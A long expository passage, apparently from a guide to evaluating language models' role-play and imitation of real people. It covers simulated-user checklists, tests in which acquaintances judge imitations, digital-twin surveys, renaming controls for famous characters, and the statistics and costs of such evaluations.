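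The marking can go wrong, as it did in an early version of the benchmark. Each conversation started with a fixed opening that included a line for the character. In the first round of marking, the simulated user settled 3,955 items, and 758 of these verdicts were based only on that line, which the model under test hadn't written. For another 706, the researchers couldn't trace the evidence to any message. They removed the fixed opening from later tests. MiniMax's free chats also start with a prewritten line for the character, so some of their 73.74 per cent coverage may come from text that the model didn't write.

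To check the final version of the simulated user, seven people each marked the same 600 items without seeing its verdicts. Its verdicts matched the majority's on 93 per cent of items. Much of that agreement could be chance, because models completed about 85 per cent of items on average. If the 600 items were typical, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.73. The seven people's agreement with each other was also 0.73 on a similar measure.

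The marking therefore seems about as consistent as human marking, at least on average. The audit doesn't show whether the questions were fair, because the annotators read conversations the simulated user had already steered. An evaluator worried about this can have a second model mark the finished transcripts.

### Passing every item

*TRACE BENCH* acknowledges that a model can satisfy many items and still be "flat or unconvincing". Suppose a model playing Dorcas tells the boatman: "The lock is shut, as the company's rules require. I have not spoken to my brother Amos for two years. He owes me four pounds. I have never been to London." She keeps the rule, gets every fact right and uses no endearments, but she sounds like someone reading out her own profile.

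A checklist also tests each statement separately, although much of a character depends on how the statements fit together. Dorcas's husband drowned in the lock she now keeps, and she won't open it in the dark. A good writer might let the boatman sense a connection without having her mention it. The profile never states the connection, so no item tests for it. The checklist would also miss an invention that the profile doesn't rule out, such as a son in Manchester who writes every week.

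Failing an item after one mistake suits facts, firm commitments and limits of knowledge better than it suits traits. A single mention of penicillin is an error however well the model plays Dorcas otherwise. But "wary of strangers" describes a tendency, and a wary woman may soften briefly when a child is ill. Novelists write such moments on purpose, but a strict checklist would push a model to make Dorcas equally suspicious in every line. For traits like this, an evaluator could instead record how often she is wary.

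Failures are therefore more informative than passes. If Dorcas says "Just this once, then" and opens the lock, the evaluator can quote the line, and anyone with the profile can see what is wrong. A perfect score shows only that this user found no such line. One model could earn it by playing Dorcas convincingly and another by reciting her profile, and the evaluator would have to read the conversations to tell them apart.

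## Asking people who know the person being imitated

In an acquaintance test, the evaluator asks people who know someone to distinguish that person's words from an imitation. A model that recites the person's profile could pass a checklist, but a friend would soon notice that the person never talks like that.

Friends are most useful as judges when the person being imitated is little known. A general-purpose judge then has only the prompt, which gives little evidence of whether that person would make a certain joke. The person could also judge the imitation, but they might recognise their own replies from memory.

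Researchers have run this test in three ways. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had people chat with one partner at a time and decide whether that partner was a human or an AI. Guo and colleagues had friends rank written replies, and Wellyanto and colleagues put the real person and the imitator in the same chat. A perfect imitation would score differently in each design, so the results aren't directly comparable.

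| | What the friend sees | What the friend decides | Score of a perfect imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | A three-minute chat with one partner | Is this a human or an AI? | About 70.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | A question and six written replies | Which reply is most likely to be the person's? | The same as the real replies |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | A ten-minute chat with two partners | Which partner is the person? | 50% |

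### Chatting with one partner

Shi and colleagues tested imitations of 12 people on 114 participants, each of whom had some acquaintance with the person imitated. The test has four steps:

1. The participant starts a chat with either the person they know or a model imitating that person. A prompt gives them a topic. Some topics need little personal knowledge, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others are about the person's life, such as a favourite holiday.
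2. The two partners take turns for three minutes. The model's replies arrive at roughly the speed at which the real person types, with random pauses.
3. The participant rates the partner from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human") and explains the rating.
4. The researchers reveal who the partner was, and the participant moves on to the next chat.

The pass rate is the share of chats in which the participant decided the partner was human. The prompted models in the table received a sample of the person's messages. The much smaller Llama models were trained further on the person's replies. "Memory" means the system could also look up facts from summaries of old conversations.

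| Partner | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.41% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 12.50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 500 training examples, with memory | 25.43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4,000 examples, with memory | 35.14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 13,000 examples, no memory | 42.11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 13,000 examples, with memory | 44.44% |
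| The real person | 70.53% |

Training on the person's own messages clearly worked better than prompting. Memory added only 2.33 points to the best model's pass rate, which could easily be chance because the rates with and without memory each have a standard error of nearly 5 points.

The real people failed to convince their own acquaintances that they were real in 29.47 per cent of their chats. The chats lasted only three minutes, and the participants knew that they might be talking to an AI. Only about 28 per cent of the chats were with the real person, so after a few reveals a participant had good reason to be suspicious.

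A perfect copy would write the same kind of messages as the person, so participants would mistake it for an AI as often as they mistake the real person for one. Its pass rate would therefore match the real people's rate of about 70.53 per cent, which is the highest rate to expect from a model. The best Llama model reached 63 per cent of that rate, and Claude reached 35 per cent of it.

A model could in principle exceed this ceiling by exaggerating the person's habits, just as a caricature can be easier to recognise than a photograph. A pass rate of 85 per cent would mean that the model convinced people more often than the person did, which would be a reason to check for exaggeration.

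The two pass rates together measure how well participants could tell the model from the person. Participants accepted the real person 70.53 per cent of the time and rejected the best model 55.56 per cent of the time. If half of their partners had been real, they would have been right (70.53 + 55.56) / 2 = 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The same calculation gives 73 per cent for Claude and 83 per cent for GPT-4o.

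A weakness of this design is that participants had to detect an AI, which is easier than detecting a bad imitation of a friend. Those who asked about current events or their partner's surroundings consistently caught the models. In a chat about watching American football, for example, a participant could ask about the recent Super Bowl half-time show. A stranger could catch a model the same way, so some of the failures are only weak evidence that the model imitated the friend badly.

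A high rating from someone who knows the person doesn't prove that the model is faithful to them. One model said it had once bought a 4K camera and used to take pictures of friends. The participant rated the response 6 out of 7 for its casual style, but said they didn't remember the person being into photography. Friends don't know everything about each other, so they can miss a plausible invention.

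Participants who often texted the person were better at spotting the imitation, but being close to the person made no significant difference. Even siblings and good friends struggled if they seldom exchanged messages with the person. An evaluator testing written conversation should therefore look for people who know how the person writes, and these may be colleagues rather than family.

### Friends and strangers

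Guo and colleagues compared raters who knew the person being imitated with raters who didn't. That person, a volunteer, answered 60 questions, half of them everyday small talk and half about opinions and preferences. Five systems built on the same small Qwen model also answered them. Raters saw the six replies to a question in random order and ranked them by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. Each source's score is the share of rankings in which it came first, which would be 16.7 per cent if all six were equally convincing.

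Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years did the ranking. The researchers excluded close relatives. Five strangers did the same task using a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographic details.

The friends ranked the real replies first most often, significantly ahead of the best imitation (p = 0.006). The strangers significantly preferred one system's replies to the real ones (p < 0.001). That system looked up the volunteer's old messages but was not trained on them. The friends ranked systems of this kind last, behind those trained on the messages.

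When asked about big and small cities, the volunteer began with a flat "Big cities". The system that strangers liked best said it leaned towards big cities because they offered more, but sometimes wanted to slow down and enjoy the quiet of a small town. Almost anyone with the volunteer's education and career could reasonably give that answer, and a stranger has no way of knowing that this person tends to be blunter.

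A judge given only a profile is in much the same position as these strangers. The result also weakens the usual argument for such judges, which is that their scores agree with those of human raters. If the raters know a real person only from a profile, close agreement may just mean that the judge gives high scores to what the raters find plausible. This is less of a problem for Dorcas, because a rater who has read her five lines knows as much about her as anyone does.

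BLEU-1, a version of BLEU that measures overlap in single words only, did surprisingly well here. Like the friends, it scored all three trained systems above the two untrained ones, and it ranked the strangers' favourite fourth out of five. The trained systems had probably learned the volunteer's short, informal phrasing, which word overlap can detect without measuring what a reply means.

The contrast between friends and strangers comes from only one volunteer and twelve raters, so the p-values look more convincing than they are. Five strangers ranking replies to 60 questions would produce 300 rankings, which the statistical test treats as independent votes. But if one stranger likes longer replies, that preference can affect 60 of those rankings. The result is good evidence that these five strangers preferred the system's replies, but weak evidence about strangers in general. Friends might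 also have found it harder to recognise a volunteer with a less distinctive way of writing.

A much larger study of public figures supports the finding about strangers. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026), 948 British adults rated answers by 112 panellists on the BBC programme *Question Time*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an imitation of each answer from only the question and the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article. When raters saw both versions side by side, they tended to find the imitation slightly more authentic, meaning more likely to be the speaker's own words.

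Raters judged real answers less authentic when Herbold and colleagues attached them to the name of a randomly chosen panellist. So members of the public could often tell when an answer came from the wrong sort of speaker, but they couldn't tell the real speaker from an imitation. In a sample of 50 pairs that raters had considered different in content, the researchers found 13 in which the imitation took a different position from the real speaker.

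The imitations had an unfair advantage because the panellists were speaking live on television while the model produced tidy written text. Raters who said they were familiar with the speaker gave much the same ratings as everyone else. But those raters knew the speaker from public appearances and might never have seen how that person talks to friends.

### Putting the person and the imitator in one chat

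Wellyanto and colleagues call their version the Personal Imitation Game, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for testing whether a machine can pass as human. A questioner chats with the real person and an impersonator in a shared room for up to ten minutes, without knowing which is which. The three discuss a set task, such as getting a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. The task and the rules discourage questions that would expose the impersonator immediately, such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?"

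The researchers first had groups of friends play against each other to find out how well a human could do as the impersonator. The questioner picked the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds, or 57 per cent, which is not distinguishable from guessing. Questioners' average confidence was still 86 per cent when they were right and 72 per cent when they were wrong.

Close friendship may help both the questioner, who knows what to look for, and the imitator, who knows what to imitate. In the group with the strongest friendships, the questioner was wrong in all three rounds, while in the two next closest groups the questioner was right every time. With only three rounds per group, though, these results could be due to chance.

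The researchers then built a system to imitate one of themselves, the paper's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, and its prompt contained the author's personality scores, a description of how he writes, a 2,400-word autobiography and relevant extracts from his old messages. Twenty of his friends played in pairs, believing that all the players were human:

1. In the first round, the system took the author's place. One friend tried to imitate him, and the other had to pick the real author. The questioner chose the system over the friend in 7 of 10 rounds.
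2. The second round was an ordinary game between the three humans, which helped to keep the system's presence secret.
3. In the third round, each friend chatted separately with the author and the system. They chose the author in 13 of 20 games.

To score 7 out of 10, the system had only to be more convincing than a friend who was improvising, so that result doesn't measure fidelity. The third round does, because it compared the system with the author. An imitation that nobody could tell from the author would win half the games, and the system won 7 of 20, or 35 per cent.

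Neither result is distinguishable from chance (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26). The 95 per cent interval for the friends' success rate in the third round is 43 to 82 per cent. Twenty games are too few to tell whether the friends were only guessing or could recognise the author four times out of five.

In the third round, the author also had to keep up two chats at once, while a separate copy of the system ran in each. This may have made him seem less like himself. The friends had also read the system's messages in the first round, when half of the friends were trying to imitate the author too, so they could have learned to recognise the system's habits or come to associate those habits with him.

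Despite these problems, having both partners in one chat avoids a weakness in *IMPersona*'s design, where a suspicious participant can call every partner an AI and lower the pass rates of both the person and the model. In the Personal Imitation Game, the questioner has to choose one of the two, so general suspicion can't lower both scores. However, the result is only relative, as with pairwise judges.

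### What people noticed

In the games between humans, most groups said they relied on word choice, small habits such as typos and emoji, and signs of conscientiousness and extraversion. They rarely mentioned the person's values, background or typing speed.

The system copied many of the author's habits but overdid them. One friend complained about too many emoji, and another noticed "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. A third said the system wrote "let's gooooo" too early, because the author usually saves it for the end of a conversation. A judge with a list of the author's favourite phrases might have rewarded all of these messages, but the friends also knew how often and when he uses those phrases.

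The system was also too agreeable. One friend called it incompetent and got no response, although the author "would've pushed back". This may be partly because the prompt included an instruction to stay on topic. Shi and colleagues saw something similar in their prompted models, which used the right abbreviations but sounded far too enthusiastic. Their trained models were closer in tone but sometimes abruptly changed the subject or their opinion.

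At least once, a friend correctly picked the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where the two had been to a bachelor party. The system was given the same exchange but didn't use this shared history. It seldom made up facts, but it also rarely used the ones it had.

These accounts come from interviews after the games, so they show what people believed they had noticed. The same cues could mislead them. Five of the seven friends who chose the system over the author in the third round said they had relied on writing style. When the researchers asked whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had been suspicious, but the question may have prompted some of those answers.

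### The person's own survey answers

A cheaper approach uses a survey instead of friends. The person fills in the survey, the model answers the same questions while imitating that person, and a program compares the two sets of answers. Researchers call a model of this kind a digital twin.

The largest test so far is *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,784 Americans took part in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share an article or apply for a job. The researchers had built a digital twin of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

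They compared the answers using accuracy and correlation. To calculate accuracy, they divided the difference between the two answers by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

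| Source of the answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Digital twin with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 that a model scored with no information about the person. On most questions, many people give fairly similar answers, so a model can come close to everyone by always giving a typical one. An earlier version of the paper, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), compares the 0.748 with people's consistency with themselves, which was 0.817 when members of the same panel answered a different set of questions twice.

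The correlation exposes this, because a model that gives everyone the same answer can't predict whose answers will be higher. The correlation was 0.197, so the twins' answers account for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the humans they were imitating (0.252).

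The twins also tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a right answer, even when their human counterparts didn't. A friend would probably find that suspicious in conversation, but the survey can detect it without a friend's help.

Surveys are easy to repeat and score, but they leave out the person's voice and share the other weaknesses of multiple-choice tests. The correlation in the table compares many people on the same question, so an evaluator with only one person to imitate can't calculate it, but can still compare the model's accuracy with and without personal information. If the two are nearly equal, the information did little to bring the model's answers closer to the person's.

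Such an evaluator could also use a judge that reads the person's real replies, as in the SIBPersona study of influencers, but would still need a few acquaintances to check the judge.

### Finding friends and keeping them alert

A person has a limited number of friends, and once they have talked to a system and learned which messages it wrote, they are no longer fresh raters for the next version. Wellyanto and colleagues note that they would need new participants to find out which parts of their system mattered. Shi and colleagues also ran short of participants. For some of the 12 people in their study, they had only 20 chats from two participants.

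Games between friends are harder still to organise, because all the players have to know each other. In their first pilot study, Wellyanto and colleagues recruited groups of three to five people and had everyone hide their own identity while guessing everyone else's. Groups of four or five who all knew each other were difficult to find, and the players got tired in sessions that lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers then cut the groups to three, gave each player one role at a time and limited rounds to ten minutes.

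Ranking is also tiring. A rater who works through all 60 of Guo and colleagues' questions has to read and order 360 replies. Shi and colleagues balanced the order of their systems so that fatigue did not always affect the same model, and had staff watch participants for signs of tiredness.

Recruiting through friends also produces narrow samples. Most of Shi and colleagues' participants were computer science students in their early twenties. The 20 friends who played against Wellyanto and colleagues' system were all men, and many worked in technology. Computer science students and technology workers may be unusually good at recognising AI writing.

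Shi and colleagues told participants the answer after each chat. This taught participants how common the models were, and may also have taught them what the imitations look like. Accuracy did not change significantly from one round to the next, but learning and fatigue could have cancelled each other out. An evaluator can avoid teaching participants either thing by saving the answers until the end.

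Wellyanto and colleagues went further and hid that an AI was playing. This kept the friends from looking for signs of a machine, so their choices were more likely to be about the author. But it also meant the friends couldn't give fully informed consent beforehand. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers explained it to the players at the end of the session.

### Consent from both sides of a conversation

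The person imitated can agree to the test, but their message archive also contains other people's words. In Wellyanto and colleagues' study, the author's archive held 434,085 messages exchanged with 2,949 people, and he had written only 38.9 per cent of them. The other people, who included friends, colleagues and former partners, had not explicitly agreed to the study.

Only the author saw the raw messages. He removed sensitive conversations and replaced names with codes before uploading anything to Google's servers, and a colleague watched each game in case the system revealed something private. Sorting the messages was hard on the author, who had to reread intimate exchanges with former partners and with friends who had since died.

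These steps reduce the risk of a leak, but the correspondents still had no say. Shi and colleagues included a conversation only if both sides had given explicit permission. The people being imitated processed their own data, so nobody else saw the raw messages. They also controlled what the model sent during the chats.

The stricter rule still left enough material. Shi and colleagues' best model was trained on about 13,000 examples per person on average, and a version trained on only 500 did about as well as Claude. An evaluator can therefore start by asking each of the few correspondents who write to the person most often. Asking everyone in an archive that covers ten years and thousands of people is hardly possible, which is a good reason to use a smaller archive.

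Protecting the correspondents also makes the results harder to check. Wellyanto and colleagues destroyed the processed messages at the end of their study, and Google has since retired the version of Gemini they used, so nobody can run the same system again. Shi and colleagues published their code but not the messages, so other researchers can repeat the procedure only with their own data, testing imitations of different people on different friends.

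## Allowing for famous characters, chance variation and cost

Evaluators use the scores from all these methods to rank models, but a ranking can be misleading even when the scorer makes no mistakes. The top model may have been trained on a lot of text about the characters, or it may have done well on these particular questions by chance. Evaluators can check for both, but the checks add to the cost.

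### Characters the model already knows

Harry Potter appears so often in training data that a model could probably play him fairly well from a blank profile. This doesn't matter if the evaluator only wants to know how well the model plays Harry, but it does if they want to predict how well it will play Dorcas, who appears in no model's training data.

Peng and Chen measured how much the character's name contributes. They replaced it throughout the prompt with a placeholder, so the profile described an "anonymous character" who was an orphaned boy. They put the name back after the model replied, so the scorer always knew who the character was. The table shows average scores for consistency with the character on CharacterEval, whose reward model gives scores from 1 to 5.

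| Model | With the name | Without the name | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.250 | 3.229 | −0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |

Only GPT-4o's drop is statistically significant, and half of it comes from the behaviour score, one of the five in the average. The paper gives Gemini an average of 3.329 with the name, but this includes a score of 3.679 that appears as 3.286 in the paper's fuller results. The table above uses 3.286, because 3.679 is also Gemini's score for human-likeness and was probably copied by mistake.

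Peng and Chen also compared named and anonymous replies directly on RoleAgentBench, a benchmark with 54 characters from Chinese and English scripts. GPT-4o mini judged each pair in both orders, and the named replies won more often. However, the judge's instructions favoured replies with richer knowledge and memories of the role. A model that recognises the character can supply these from its training, including details the profile leaves out.

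A model can recognise a character without the name, so the small changes on CharacterEval don't show that fame hardly matters. Peng and Chen left the names of friends and enemies in place, and they acknowledge that these, along with nicknames and well-known traits, may give the character away. In one of their examples, Professor McGonagall asks Draco Malfoy about a flying lesson, and her question mentions Potter, Gryffindor and Quidditch. In the anonymous version, the model's reply brings up Longbottom and his Remembrall, which the question doesn't mention. The profile or the earlier dialogue may have supplied these details, but anyone who had read the novels would know who was speaking.

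The experiment therefore measures only what the name adds to the other clues, and the full effect of familiarity could be much larger. The placeholder could also lower scores by making the prompt awkward to read. To check, an evaluator can use the same placeholder for invented characters, whose names carry no information. If their scores fall as much, the cause is the placeholder.

It also helps to ask the model, in a separate conversation, to name the character in the anonymous prompt. If it correctly answers "Draco Malfoy", it still recognises the character without the name. The evaluator can then report scores for recognised and unrecognised characters separately.

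### Renaming the whole cast

A more thorough method is to give every character a new name. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of mock politeness based on the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort warmly congratulates a rival on her pregnancy, although everyone present knows the Emperor has hardly visited her. The model has to work out what the speaker means, what a listener privately concludes or whether the politeness is genuine.

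The researchers made two sets of new names and changed aliases and titles to match, but kept the dialogue, ranks and relationships. They then gave five models the same 508 multiple-choice questions with the original names and with each new set. The scores for the new names are averages over the two sets.

| Model | Original names | New names | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.91% | 58.17% | −9.74 |
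| Qwen3-8B, trained on this drama | 63.39% | 64.07% | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.81% | 58.27% | −3.54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.50% | 52.66% | −3.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 36.22% | 32.48% | −3.74 |

Renaming changed the ranking as well as the scores. Qwen3.8-Max came first with the original names, but with the new ones it dropped level with DeepSeek, well behind the small trained model. The small model had been trained on an expert's explanations of scenes in the same drama. Its stable score suggests that it had learned to interpret the insults and didn't depend on the names.

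This tests comprehension rather than role-play, since the model answers as a reader. The drop may be much larger or smaller when a model has to play a character. The plot and dialogue also remain, so a model could still recognise the drama. But the method would work for role-play too, and the prompt reads more naturally than one with a placeholder.

Other researchers avoid famous characters. Xu and colleagues left very popular books out of LifeChoice, and *A Persona Dialogue Dataset of Lesser-Known Characters* (Uehara and Inaba, 2025) provides dialogue for characters that models are less likely to have learned about. An obscure novel still contains the character's real replies, which can be compared with the model's.

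### Adding a personality type

Peng and Chen then tested whether a description of personality would make up for the missing name. They added the character's four-letter personality type to the anonymous prompt and explained what the letters mean. The type came from the model's self-report, an interview or votes on the Personality Database website. The table shows consistency scores on CharacterEval, averaged over three runs, for the 43 characters with a type on that website.

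| Model | No type | Self-report | Interview | Website votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.801 | 2.975 | 2.960 | 2.875 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.254 | 3.282 | 3.262 | 3.289 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.898 | 2.887 | 2.884 | 2.887 |

On this measure, only GPT-4o improved significantly when given personality information, and Llama's scores fell slightly, though Peng and Chen conclude that such information "consistently improves" role-playing. Over 90 per cent of GPT-4o's gain with self-reported types came from the behaviour score, which rose from 2.541 to 3.337. GPT-4o's score for accurate knowledge fell from 3.021 to 2.920.

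It is also odd that the self-reported types helped GPT-4o more than the website's did. In *InCharacter*, self-report often disagreed with the website's labels, so if the gain came from a better understanding of the character, the website's types should have helped at least as much. Any mention of personality may instead make GPT-4o act more expressively. In the Malfoy example, he scoffs and crosses his arms in the reply written with a personality type, but makes no gestures in the anonymous reply without one. An evaluator could test this explanation by giving the model a type that is wrong for the character, and if the score still rises, the gain has little to do with fidelity.

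The head-to-head results are mixed too. A poster by Peng and Chen reports how often replies with added personality information won, tied or lost against replies without it on RoleAgentBench. The table averages these shares over both tasks, the three sources and two personality scales.

| Model | Wins with personality | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 31% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 40% | 27% |
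| Llama 3.1 405B | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Llama's tie rate is higher than the 50 per cent expected from a judge that chooses at random, so the Llama comparison provides almost no information. Two psychology students who knew the Harry Potter series well also preferred the replies Gemini wrote with personality information, although they often disagreed with each other (kappa was 0.415 on one task and 0.308 on the other).

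### Margins of error

Even with obscure characters and a perfect scorer, a score depends partly on which questions the evaluator happened to ask. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent questions, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

If a model playing Dorcas gets 160 of 200 questions right, its score is 80 per cent and the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.055, or about 5.5 percentage points. Its true rate on questions of this kind could easily be 75 or 85 per cent. With 50 questions the margin would be 11 points, and with 800 it would be 2.8, because halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

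When two models answer the same questions, evaluators can compare them more sensitively by looking only at the questions that exactly one model got right. Suppose model A scores 6 percentage points higher than model B on 200 questions, a lead of 12 correct answers. If A alone was right on 18 questions and B alone on 6, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. If those counts were 42 and 30, the lead would still be 12, but a gap this large would arise by chance about 20 per cent of the time. The two overall percentages don't show this difference, so evaluators should publish the results for each question.

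Acquaintance tests need more rounds than they usually get. Suppose friends can pick the real person over an imitation 65 per cent of the time, and an evaluator wants to show that this is better than guessing. Two conventions set the number of rounds. The evaluator accepts a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference when the friends are only guessing, and wants an 80 per cent chance (called the power) of detecting the difference if it is real. The number needed is then approximately

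n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.65 − 0.5))² ≈ 85.

With 20 rounds, as in the last part of the Personal Imitation Game, an evaluator has only about a one in four chance of detecting a true rate of 65 per cent. To detect a true rate of 60 per cent, the evaluator needs about 194 rounds.

Correlations across a handful of models are just as uncertain. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 with six models, 0.65 with ten and 0.45 with twenty. The correlation of 0.66 between LifeChoice accuracy and human ratings of acting, based on six models, is well below that threshold. On *RP-Bench*, a community-run benchmark of 20 models, the correlations between users' votes and various judges' scores range from −0.31 to −0.07. These correlations are no evidence that the judges share users' preferences, but they are too close to zero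 to show that the judges rank models in the opposite order to users.

Testing many differences also produces some false alarms. A table of 20 models contains 190 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, a 5 per cent test would still find a "significant" difference in about nine or ten of those pairs. The same reasoning supports Peng and Chen's result for GPT-4o. They compared 12 scores for each of three models, which should produce about two false alarms in total if names make no difference. Their full results show five significant drops, all for GPT-4o. The 12 scores aren't independent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the five drops.

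### What repeat runs measure

A model may give different answers when an evaluator repeats a test. Kang and colleagues ran the untrained Qwen3-8B 62 times on the same 216 questions, with settings that made it always choose the most likely next piece of text. Its score still ranged from 34.3 to 41.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Running the test once before and once after a change could therefore show a difference of several points that the change did not cause. The renaming test used more questions and combined three option orders, which should reduce this noise, but the drops of 3 to 4 points are still less certain than Qwen3.8-Max's drop of nearly 10.

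A small spread between repeat runs shows that a score is stable on one set of questions, but another set could still give a different result. For Qwen3-8B, the margin of error from having only 216 questions is about 6.5 points, nearly twice the margin calculated from the standard deviation of its repeat runs.

When a judge scores the replies, scores can change between runs both because the model writes new replies and because the judge marks inconsistently. Having the judge score the same replies again shows how much of the variation comes from the judge. If its marks change a lot, the evaluator can average several marks for each reply or find a more consistent judge.

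Wang and colleagues used three runs in *CoSER*, which give only a rough idea of the spread. They reported spreads in character fidelity from 0.13 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.95 for Qwen-2-7B. DeepSeek-V3 may be steadier, or its three scores may have been close by chance. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half the value calculated from three runs to six times that value.

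The top five models in their table also have very close scores. GPT-4o, Doubao-pro, Gemini Pro, CoSER-70B and Step-2 have overall averages between 58.94 and 59.95, and each average varied by 0.22 to 0.75 points over the three runs. It would be safer to call them a leading group than to rank them.

### Several votes from one person

The margin formula assumes that every vote is independent, which votes from the same person usually aren't. A common correction is

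effective number of votes = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where *m* is the number of votes per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's votes. If *r* is 0, each vote counts in full. If *r* is 1, everyone always repeats the same preference, and the effective number of votes is just the number of people.

If *r* were only 0.1, 300 rankings from Guo and colleagues' five strangers would carry as much information as about 43 independent ones. *RP-Bench* has 2,013 votes from 338 people, or about six each. With the same *r*, those votes would be equivalent to about 1,350 independent votes, or fewer if a few enthusiasts had cast most of them.

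A simpler approach is to average each person's votes and treat the average as a single result. If all five strangers preferred the same system, the probability of such agreement by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The evaluator would therefore need at least six people, however many questions each one answered.

Characters create the same problem as raters. CharacterEval has 8,032 questions but only 77 characters, and a model that misunderstands one character will probably get many of that character's questions wrong. Peng and Chen's finding that distinctive personalities benefit more from personality information is especially uncertain because only three characters on RoleAgentBench had a distinctive type by self-report. Even hundreds of questions about them would provide evidence about only three characters.

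### Counting the work

Wang and colleagues' test in *CoSER* has 200 scenes, and the judge scores four qualities in separate calls. Three runs take 200 × 4 × 3 = 2,400 judge calls for each model, or 50,400 for the 21 models in their main results. Each model also has to simulate the scenes, which takes up to 20 turns per scene, or 12,000 turns over the three runs, and another model has to choose the speaker for each turn. Running everything again without the characters' names would double the work.

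Human raters take much longer. The *CoSER* annotators needed about 15 minutes to read and score one scene as acted by seven models. With only one person rating each scene, the 60 scenes they rated would have taken about 15 hours, and all 200 would take about 50.

Shi and colleagues held over 1,000 three-minute chats in *IMPersona*, which took at least 50 hours of participants' time, not counting the time spent on forms. The people being imitated took part as themselves in 285 of the chats, which adds about 14 hours of their time. By comparison, training an imitation cost less than $5 in computing.

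In an acquaintance test, finding people is usually harder than paying for their time. The 85 rounds needed to distinguish 65 per cent accuracy from guessing would take about 14 hours at ten minutes each. But for the rounds to be fully independent, the evaluator would need 85 different friends of the same person.

The table compares the methods. "Ground truth needed" includes human labels and ratings where a method has nothing firmer to rely on.

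| Method | Set-up cost | Cost per new character | Repeatability | Ground truth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test | Moderate: write and check questions | Moderate: new questions and answers | Very high | Events in the source, or answers that readers agree on |
| Personality interview | Low: reuse an existing scale | Low to moderate: several people label the character | Fairly high | Human personality labels |
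| Judge without a reference | Low: write a rubric | Very low: a profile | Moderate, and scores change with the judge | None to run it; human ratings or known errors to check it |
| Reward model | Very high: thousands of human ratings | Very low: a profile | High while the evaluator keeps the same model | Human ratings of other replies |
| Scoring against a reference | High: extract scenes and real replies | Low if the source has dialogue; impossible if no real replies exist | Moderate for one scene, higher over hundreds | The character's real words |
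| Profile checklist | Moderate: build and test a simulated user | Moderate: write and check about 27 items | Fairly high with the same simulated user | The profile |
| Acquaintance test | High: consent, message archive and chat software | Very high: another person and their friends | Low, because friends can't come fresh to a second test | The real person and people who know them |

With a fixed budget, adding new scenes usually makes a score more precise than repeating the same ones does. Suppose a model's score varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 15 points, and between runs of the same scene with a standard deviation of 10. Running 200 scenes three times gives a margin of ±2.2 points, while running 600 different scenes once gives ±1.4 points for the same 2,400 judge calls. The evaluator can still repeat a few dozen scenes to measure the variation between runs. Repeating every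 scene makes sense mainly when new ones take a lot of work, such as when somebody has to find them in a novel and check them by hand.
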